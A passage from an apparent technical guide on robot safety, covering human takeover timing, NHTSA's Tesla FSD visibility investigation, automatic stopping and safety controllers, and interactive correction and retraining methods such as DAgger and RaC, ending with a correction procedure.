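These studies concern one driver in one car, but a robot operator may have to supervise several machines. Suppose ten robots run one-minute rollouts back to back, using the detector from the earlier base-rate example, which raises an alarm in 5.85% of rollouts. The operator gets about 35 alarms an hour. If each takes a minute to handle, about half of new alarms arrive while the operator is still handling an earlier one. For those alarms, $t_{\text{person}}$ includes the time the operator needs to finish with the earlier alarm, which could add tens of seconds. An evaluator who measures reaction times with only one robot would miss this delay.

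### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has been involved in crashes where the warning to the driver came too late. FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road, and glare, fog or dust can hide the car ahead. A degradation detection system should recognize when this happens and alert the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into whether it does.

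NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

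Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to underreporting.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA must take this step before it can pursue a recall, as Chakraborty reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). In its opening summary, NHTSA extends the concern to the updated detection system and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

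In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the separate parts of the time budget, including the time from when something obscures the view until the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. A robot developer could provide the same measurements for an arm. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NHTSA has closed the case or that Tesla has issued a recall over it.

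The crashes show that a handoff can fail before the person has any chance to react. If $t_{\text{detect}}$ uses up the whole time budget, even a fast driver can help only by noticing the danger without the alert. In its letter, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Removing the chime is a concern because the takeover research found that people respond more slowly to alerts they can only see.

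The driving system and its detector also depended on the same cameras, so glare could disable both at once. A surgical robot's frozen camera caused a similar problem for detectors that compared the policy's sampled actions. Glare would not have affected a radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

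None of this shows that imitation learning is the cause. The alleged defect is in the system that detects poor visibility, and a car with hand-written driving rules could hit the same vehicle if its cameras were blinded and the driver got no warning. Like PE25012, the investigation includes older versions of FSD with much more hand-written code. Imitation might still have contributed, for instance if a policy trained on human driving kept its speed where a cautious rule would slow down. Testing this would require running different driving policies through the same glare with the same cameras and warnings, and the public files contain no such comparison.

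### What the robot can do by itself

When nobody can respond in time, the robot needs an automatic response. The most obvious one is to stop before contact. A sensor measures the distance $d$ to the nearest person, and the low-level controller starts braking when

$$d \le v_p\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

Here $v_r$ is the robot's speed toward the person, $v_p$ is the person's speed toward the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, and $a$ is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the person moves before the robot stops. The other two are the distances the robot moves before and during braking.

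If the person and the robot both move at 0.5 meters per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the distance is 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 centimeters. The robot hand that was 25 centimeters away can therefore stop in time, even if the person is reaching toward it. The controller must be able to interrupt an action chunk, or the chunk's blind time adds to $t_r$.

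The same formula gives a speed limit for every distance. At 10 centimeters, the robot can stop before contact if it is moving at no more than about 0.22 meters per second. At 5 centimeters, it must already be still, because the person's hand covers that distance during the reaction time. Slowing down gradually lets the robot keep working when someone is only passing by and reduces the force of any collision, though a slow arm can still trap a hand against a door frame.

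Once the robot is touching someone, stopping may not be enough. In the earlier example, the arm kept pushing a blocked door with 50 newtons, and it could push just as hard on a trapped hand. If the controller makes the arm yield under contact by lowering its stiffness from 1,000 newtons per meter to 200, the force falls to 10 newtons. Yielding limits the squeeze but comes too late to prevent the first impact, and if it is done carelessly, the arm may lower whatever it is carrying onto the person.

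Retreating can free a trapped hand completely. The arm can usually retreat best along the path it just took, because that path was clear a moment ago, though someone may have stepped into it since. The direction also depends on what is trapping the hand. If the microwave door is pinching someone's fingers against the frame, the gripper has to pull the door open, because letting go and backing away could leave the fingers trapped.

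### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the arm is carrying a pan of hot soup. Braking at 5 meters per second squared tilts the liquid's surface by about 27 degrees relative to the pan, and sloshing can increase the tilt. Braking at 1 meter per second squared tilts it by only about 6 degrees, but the arm then needs half a second to stop. With the other values unchanged, the controller has to start braking 47.5 centimeters away instead of 17.5. Holding still afterward may also be unsafe if the pan is above someone's lap. Moving away slowly and putting the pan down may be better.

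A humanoid has to keep controlling its balance while it stops. If it freezes mid-step with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the foot and leaning 2 degrees past the point of balance, it will tip to about 27 degrees in one second, well before an average person would have taken over. Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency stop for many robot arms with brakes, but it could make a humanoid fall onto the person who pressed the button.

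To address this problem, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 also alerts people with sounds and with lights or other visible cues when it is about to move. The company says safety control software controls the stopping and sitting in real time. Sitting lowers the robot's center of mass, so it has less far to fall.

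The published description doesn't say how long Digit 5 takes to sit, at what distance it reacts or how often it misses a detection. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but the company unveiled Digit 5 only in September 2026, so most of those hours presumably come from models that worked behind barriers. They are weak evidence of how safely Digit 5 works beside people. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

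Stopping a car in the wrong place can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 in which a Tesla Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so it is unknown whether a safety response, another fault or the driver stopped the cars. Where possible, a car should slow gradually and leave the lane, but that requires working sensors, so a car that waits until glare has blinded all its cameras may have no safe response left.

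### A safety controller that doesn't trust the policy

The policy's confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to stop, slow or retreat, because a policy can be highly confident in a wrong action. An independent safety controller instead checks measured quantities, such as distance, speed and force, against fixed limits. It sits between the policy and the motors and blocks any action that fails these checks.

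Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for this arrangement. They propose a monitoring layer that assesses risk and an intervention layer with two gates. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans and triggers replanning, and an action gate enforces physical limits on each command. They accept that training can make a policy's usual behavior safer, but object that with training alone, nothing outside the policy can block a harmful action it produces in an unfamiliar situation.

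Kim and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they argue for their approach without measuring whether it reduces injuries. They acknowledge that an action gate such as a distance limit can't detect the danger of handing someone a knife blade first, because the robot is supposed to come close to a person during a handover. A model that judges plans might detect the danger, but it can hallucinate, and it can't guarantee that the movement itself will be safe. They therefore want both gates. For a fast collision, the action gate matters more because it doesn't need to understand the task.

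A failure detector and a safety controller are independent only if they use separate sensors. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous situations. If their misses are unrelated, both fail in 1% of dangerous situations. But if they share a camera that glare blinds in 5% of dangerous situations, both fail in at least 5%, however good the software is. A separate proximity sensor connected to its own computer avoids this particular weakness. An evaluator can test this by covering the policy's cameras and moving a dummy hand toward the robot, which should still stop.

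### The cost of too many alarms

Raising an alarm at the first slight sign of trouble gives a person more time to take over, but the alarm can come too early. Liang and colleagues describe how drivers' takeovers improve with more time, then get worse again when the request comes so early that nothing seems wrong. Drivers can mistake such a request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Frequent false alarms could have the same effect. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous rollouts, but so many of its alarms are false that the supervisor responds in time to only 60% of the real ones. Together, the detector and supervisor prevent harm in 54% of dangerous rollouts. With a stricter threshold, the detector might catch only 80%, but if the supervisor then responds in time to 90% of those alarms, they prevent harm in 72%. These response rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure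 the real ones, but the example shows why the most sensitive detector isn't always the safest.

Reducing false alarms can make a system miss more real cases. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether any of them had this effect. A developer who raises an alarm threshold because customers complain should have to answer the same question.

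Automatic responses make this trade-off easier, because a false alarm that slows an arm for two seconds does little harm and doesn't take up anyone's attention. The developer can set a low threshold for slowing the arm and save the loud alarm for cases where a person needs to decide something.

### Choosing between handoff and automatic response

The choice depends mainly on how soon harm could happen and on whether the robot can wait safely.

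| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Harm could happen before a slow responder would act | The safety controller acts at once, and the person hears about it afterward |
| The robot can wait safely for as long as necessary | It first stops, sits or puts down its load, then asks for help |
| The robot can wait safely only for a limited time | It asks for help at once, and a second automatic response starts if nobody answers in time |
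| The danger depends on context, as with a knife, and nothing has moved yet | A person approves the action before it starts |
| No automatic response is safe with people nearby | Keep people out of reach, or don't run the task |

"A slow responder" should mean someone at least as slow as the slowest one in a hundred. The evaluator should calculate the time to harm for the fastest plausible approach, such as a child running toward the arm, and count any wait while the supervisor deals with other robots as part of the response time.

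Putting the robot in a safe state before asking for help is the most useful of these rules, because the supervisor then doesn't have to respond by a deadline. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to reach a stationary arm with an empty gripper, the robot loses only 20 seconds of work.

The limits on force, speed and distance should stay on after the person takes over, because someone who grabs a controller in a hurry can steer the robot's arm into a bystander. The cars that switched off lane keeping as they sounded the warning removed that help just when the driver most needed it. The person may need to override a limit, for example to pull a door off trapped fingers, but doing so should require a deliberate action.

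Finally, the developer should test handoffs with unannounced drills, run during the ordinary work of the people who will supervise the robot. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, the developer needs about 300 independent drills with no late responses to show that no more than 1% of responses are late. If that is too many to run, the developer doesn't have the evidence to rely on a person where a late response could injure someone, and should use an automatic response instead.

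## Correcting the robot and retraining it

When a person takes over from the policy, the recording shows a situation the policy handled badly and what the person did about it. In interactive correction, people correct the policy in situations it reached by itself, and the developer retrains it on those corrections. This can teach the policy to recover from its own drift, which ordinary demonstrations seldom show. But collecting the corrections requires letting a faulty policy control the robot, and retraining produces a new policy that nobody has tested.

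### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the classic method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). After an initial round of ordinary demonstrations, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
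3. Add these pairs to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and go back to step 1.

If the gripper tends to stop five millimeters to the left of the microwave handle, step 1 records images of that miss, and in step 2 the demonstrator labels them with a movement to the right. In early rounds, the demonstrator can also control the robot for a random share of the timesteps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend whole rollouts stuck in one place. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation, which may be from an earlier round.

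Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. More laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, so mistakes during training did no damage, but a kitchen robot trained this way could break a glass jug.

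### When a mistake can't be undone

The main theoretical result limits how much worse the policy can do than the demonstrator over $H$ steps:

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} u\,\varepsilon_t = u\,\varepsilon H$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the policy itself reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is its average over the steps. The term $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward.

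The derivation of the bound starts with a rollout that the demonstrator controls throughout. The policy then controls the first step, then the first two, and so on up to all $H$. Each extension gives the policy one more action before the demonstrator takes over, so it adds at most $u$, and only when the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's.

For behavior cloning, the corresponding bound was $\varepsilon H^2$, with $\varepsilon$ measured in the demonstrator's situations. With $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that bound is 40. If the demonstrator can correct any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound $u\varepsilon H$ is only 1. But if the mistake breaks the jug, and a broken jug adds a cost of 1 at every remaining step, $u$ can be as high as 200 and the bound is 40 again.

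The same holds if we count each rollout once, as harmful or harmless. $u$ is then the largest increase in the chance of harm that one wrong action can cause, even if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. If the demonstrator could still prevent the harm 95% of the time, $u$ is 0.05 and the policy adds at most 1 percentage point to the demonstrator's rate of harm. If the wrong action crushes a finger, $u$ is 1 and the limit is 20 percentage points, the same as for behavior cloning with that $\varepsilon$. DAgger's advantage comes from recoverable mistakes, so it helps least when the harm is irreversible.

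This bound can't be used to estimate an actual harm rate. DAgger's guarantee of a small $\varepsilon$ assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, and a policy that outputs joint angles almost never matches the demonstrator exactly.

### Who decides when to intervene

DAgger in its original form is awkward for human demonstrators. If the policy controls every step, the demonstrator has to steer without affecting the robot's motion. If control switches at random from step to step, the robot seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that both problems make the labels worse and can make the combined system unstable. In its method, a person watches the policy, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers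 go into the dataset.

The HG-DAgger paper tested its method on a real car, with a safety driver aboard, that had to weave between simulated stationary cars. In the final test, the behavior cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The first two policies drove only about a kilometer each, so a difference of one collision could easily be luck.

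The software also used the takeovers to set a threshold for a failure detector. Each time the person took over, it recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per meter when it started in a situation where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in one below it.

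*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) instead lets the robot decide whether to act. The robot may act only when several trained policies agree closely enough. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the EnsembleDAgger rule also requires the policies' average action to be close to the person's, so the person has to supply an action at every step. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the decision on how novel and how risky the situation is, within a budget for human help.

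A person can notice when a policy is confidently wrong, such as when it reaches for a mug that is no longer there, but must watch constantly and react quickly enough to intervene. Kelly and colleagues accept that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't do this. A robot that asks for help when it is uncertain reduces the need for constant watching, but it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. EnsembleDAgger can catch such errors by comparing the policy's action with the person's, but the person has to keep giving commands that the robot may not follow. For a robot arm near people, it seems best to let either the person or the detector interrupt the policy, but not to rely on either to prevent fast collisions.

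### Limits while an unfinished policy is in control

The early rounds are the most dangerous, because the policy is at its worst and the method depends on seeing its mistakes. Limits on speed, force and workspace reduce the danger if they are enforced in the low-level controller, where the policy can't change them.

The speed limit should depend on how long the supervisor takes to stop the arm. Suppose the jug stands 20 centimeters from the gripper, and the supervisor needs 2.9 seconds to stop the arm once a problem is visible, the average estimated for a handoff. The arm then has to move at less than 7 centimeters per second to stop before it reaches the jug. A workspace limit keeps the gripper out of the places where people stand. A force limit can make an injury less severe, so that a finger is pinched instead of crushed. It therefore lowers $u$ in DAgger's bound, whereas more corrections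 lower $\varepsilon$.

Limits can also distort the data. Suppose an operator pulls at a stuck door with a command that would produce 120 newtons, but the controller caps the force at 40. If the dataset stores the original command, the policy learns to command 120 newtons, and the robot will pull that hard once somebody raises the cap. The developer should store the capped command. Corrections recorded at low speed also don't show how soup sloshes at full speed, so the developer needs to test again with guards in place before raising the speed limit.

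### Corrections and practice in π\*0.6

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 combines human corrections with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues use the corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They point out that a person taking over disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

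For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with corrections. Throughput, measured in boxes completed per hour, fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts without corrections, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. On the harder laundry and espresso tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved.

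Another test used retraining to remove one specific mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A developer could perhaps remove a harmful habit the same way, by counting it as a failure, but the robot would have to perform the habit many times during training.

The study measured success and throughput, not force or damage. Throughput can rise because the robot wastes fewer attempts or because it moves faster, and faster movement makes collisions more forceful. Amin and colleagues also warn that the policy can behave aggressively if the effect of the "favorable" mark it receives at run time is exaggerated too much. An evaluator should treat the amount of exaggeration as part of the policy version.

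### Teaching the robot to back up and try again

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the operator two rules. The first is to move the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current step of the task. The second is to end the rollout after that step, because later steps would otherwise start from situations the policy might never reach by itself. Operators tend not to back up unless told to. In a sample from DROID, a large public robot dataset, only 3.68% of episodes contained a recovery.

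A policy trained with RaC on 5 hours of data hung a shirt on a hanger and returned it to the rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. RaC also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections, and success rose with the number of recoveries the policy made.

More attempts also give the robot more chances to do harm. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time and has a 2% chance of breaking something. Allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 93.6%, but the robot then makes 1.56 attempts on average, so the chance of breakage rises to about 3.1%. An evaluator who measures only the success rate would record a large improvement and miss the added breakage.

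Hu and colleagues measured success and the number of completed steps, not force or damage. They mention a simulated robot, trained on ordinary demonstrations, that kept pushing with excessive force until a part went in, and they counted that rollout as a success.

*InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring danger. Its policy steers a wheeled robot through a simulated warehouse using the robot's camera and four ceiling cameras. In the recovery stage, the policy drives until the robot is more than half a meter off the demonstrated path. A route-planning program then steers the robot back, and the policy trains on that return route.

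In one task, forklifts blocked some of the aisles. Before the recovery stage, the policy reached its goal in 77.8% of 72 scenarios. It had learned to copy its own heading, so a slight turn at the start made it cross to the opposite aisle even when the aisle ahead was free. Extra training with six recovery recordings raised success to 100%, while the same amount of extra training without them left it at 75.0%. In those recordings, a slight turn no longer predicted a crossing, so the policy had to use the ceiling cameras.

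In the other task, the policy already reached the right object every time, so the success rate alone would have shown no change. But the recovery stage raised the policy's average closest distance to a shelf from 0.71 to 1.27 meters, compared with 1.47 meters in the demonstrations. That average could still hide a few near misses. This task also had no comparison without recoveries, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Vierling and colleagues did not run the recovery stage on their real robot.

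### A correction module that learns on the job

Retraining a large policy takes time, so Guo and colleagues leave it unchanged and train a small module that adds a correction to each of its actions. The module updates after every takeover, while the operator keeps correcting the robot. The module fails badly if it receives the large policy's action as an input, as the thermal-pad task showed.

The reason is simple algebra. Let $a_b$ be the large policy's action, $a_h$ the operator's, and $\Delta$ the module's output. The training target for $\Delta$ is $a_h - a_b$, so the error is

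$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator directly with the combined action $a_b + \Delta$. Suppose the large policy commands 3 degrees and the operator commands 1. A module that receives the 3 can cancel it by outputting −3 plus its own guess at the operator's 1, and it is then learning the whole task from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues therefore give the module only the size of the large policy's step, along with the images, the joint positions and the time.

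On a real arm that inserted three kinds of plugs, two hours of takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the large policy on the same amount of human work, as in HG-DAgger, gave 20.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 trials. Guo and colleagues did not measure force, although a misaligned plug can damage a socket.

Several of their choices could also remove safety information from the corrections. The training target follows the operator's path but keeps the large policy's step length, because operators often move slowly only to be precise. This raised success in simulation from 77.5% to 95.0%. But if an operator slows down because someone's hand is near, the target omits the slowdown.

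When nobody takes over, the module trains on its own output, as if the action had been acceptable. A supervisor who can't see that the arm is pressing too hard therefore unknowingly approves the push. The module also changes after each takeover, so harmless trials with an earlier version aren't evidence that the current one is safe. The developer should freeze the module before any safety test and limit how large a correction it can add.

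### Generating failures instead of waiting for them

Developers can simulate failures to collect examples of recovery without breaking anything. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes a planned movement that works and shifts it, rotates it or stalls the arm. If the task then fails, the software looks for a movement back toward the correct path, and keeps it only if replaying it makes the task succeed. This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and recoveries for three tasks with cubes.

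They used the pairs to train a separate vision-language model that checks the robot every ten steps and corrects it when needed. Average success rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for the weakest of three VLAs and from 90.7% to 98.7% for the strongest. The study measured success, speed, and how well the model recognized failures and chose corrections, but not collisions, force or damage. A recovery that knocked into something would pass the study's check as long as the cube ended up in the right place.

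Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, use failures from the policy's own rollouts, which include kinds of failure that nobody thought to design. They train one action generator on successes and another on failures, then subtract a multiple of the failure generator's output while the robot's next action takes shape. The multiple is

$$\lambda = \alpha\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two generators' outputs and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. When successes and failures begin with the same reaching movement, $\theta$ is near zero and the failure generator has almost no influence. When the outputs point in opposite directions, $\lambda$ reaches $2\alpha$.

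On a real arm picking up a cube, this raised success from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. The reported results are only success rates. The failure generator is trained on failed tasks, so a rollout that slams the microwave door open would be used to train the success generator instead. Steering away from known failures can also lead to an action that neither generator was trained on, and success in simulation fell when $\alpha$ was too high.

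Most of these studies would not have detected a policy that became more harmful as it improved:

| Method | Main result | What it measured about harm |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No collisions in a short road test | Collisions with simulated cars, departures from the road |
| π\*0.6 | About half as many failures on the hardest tasks | Nothing separately; spills and drops counted as failures |
| RaC | 78.3% success at hanging shirts | Nothing |
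| InfraVLA, recovery stage | From 77.8% to 100% success with blocked aisles | Distance to shelves, in simulation |
| Online residual imitation | From 10.0% to 53.3% success at inserting plugs | Nothing |
| FailSafe | Up to 22.6 points more success | Nothing |
| Failing Forward | From 50% to 92% success at picking up a cube | Nothing |

### Late and inconsistent corrections

Suppose the gripper starts to slip off the door handle and the operator takes over 1.5 seconds later, or 75 steps at 50 steps per second. HG-DAgger and RaC leave those steps out of the dataset, so the policy learns how to recover from a bad slip but not what to do when the slip begins. In simulation, Vierling and colleagues start some corrections earlier by picking a random takeover moment between the last step on the path and the step where the robot has clearly left it.

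People can't take over before they notice a problem, but a developer can later return to that moment in the log and record a demonstration from there. The demonstration should start from a state the policy reached itself, because Vierling and colleagues found that recoveries from staged starting points made performance worse.

Corrections also vary with the operator and the moment. One person may pull the gripper back while another keeps pushing forward, and a hurried correction can be rougher than the mistake. π\*0.6 still gives every correction the favorable mark. Guo and colleagues instead give less weight to takeovers that end while the arm is still moving. If the operator's last step is one-fifth as large as the large policy's average step, the takeover gets a weight of 0.8. If it is at least as large, the weight is zero. This filters out some careless corrections, but a takeover in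 which the operator quickly pulls the arm away from someone's hand and lets go in mid-movement would also get a weight of zero.

### When retraining makes something else worse

Retraining changes the whole policy, not only its behavior in the corrected situation. For example, box throughput dropped after the first round of π\*0.6. In Kelly and colleagues' simulations, DAgger's driving also became unstable in later rounds, possibly because the policy had control more often and the person's labels got worse. Ross and colleagues guarantee only that some policy in the sequence is good, so DAgger ends by choosing among them.

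Keeping the old data helps, since a policy trained only on new corrections could lose its ability to do the ordinary task. Amin and colleagues also start each round from the same pre-trained model instead of the previous round's policy, which they found helps avoid gradual drift. Even with both measures, retraining could introduce a new danger, such as the robot making recovery motions when nothing is wrong, and a higher average success rate could easily hide it.

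### A correction procedure

1. **Log the moments before each intervention.** Keep at least the last ten seconds of images, forces, commands and executed movements, together with the policy version and the operator's name. Continue recording until the robot is safe again.

2. **Separate near-harm from inefficiency.** An arm heading for a hand and an arm dithering over a cup may both lead to a takeover, but they need different responses. Use the harm thresholds from the original tests, and have someone other than the operator do the sorting. Where a simulator can reproduce the scene, let the policy continue from the logged state without the intervention, to find out whether it would have done harm.

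3. **Check the corrections before training on them.** Apply the same force limits as in the audit of the demonstrations. Replace rough corrections with gentle ones, and add demonstrations from earlier in the rollout where the operator took over late. For near-harm, first consider a physical limit or a change to the workspace, because retraining may not work.

4. **Retrain on the old and new data together.** Keep the previous version so that you can return to it.

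5. **Rerun the earlier tests on the new version.** These include the perturbation tests, the tests with changed cues and the harm measurements. Add every near-harm case to the set permanently. Run the old and new versions from the same starting states, and investigate each case where only the new one does harm. Recalibrate the failure detector too, because its threshold was set for the old policy.

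6. **Return to guarded trials and restart the count of harmless ones.** Relax the limits one at a time, as with any new policy.

7. **Track interventions per hour, by type.** Also record who was supervising, what the robot was doing and how long anyone was within reach.

A fall in interventions per hour is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safer. Suppose supervisors used to intervene 12 times an hour, 10 times for inefficiency and twice for near-harm, and now intervene 3 times, once for inefficiency and twice for near-harm. The robot has become more efficient but no less dangerous. The rate can also fall because supervisors have grown bored or trusting, because the robot got easier work, or because the remaining harm doesn't show on video, such as an arm straining against a hinge.

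A second person can find dangers that the supervisor missed by occasionally watching recordings of rollouts without interventions and checking the force readings. Even if supervisors miss nothing, 20 hours without a near-harm intervention are compatible with a rate of 0.15 per hour, or about one every seven hours.
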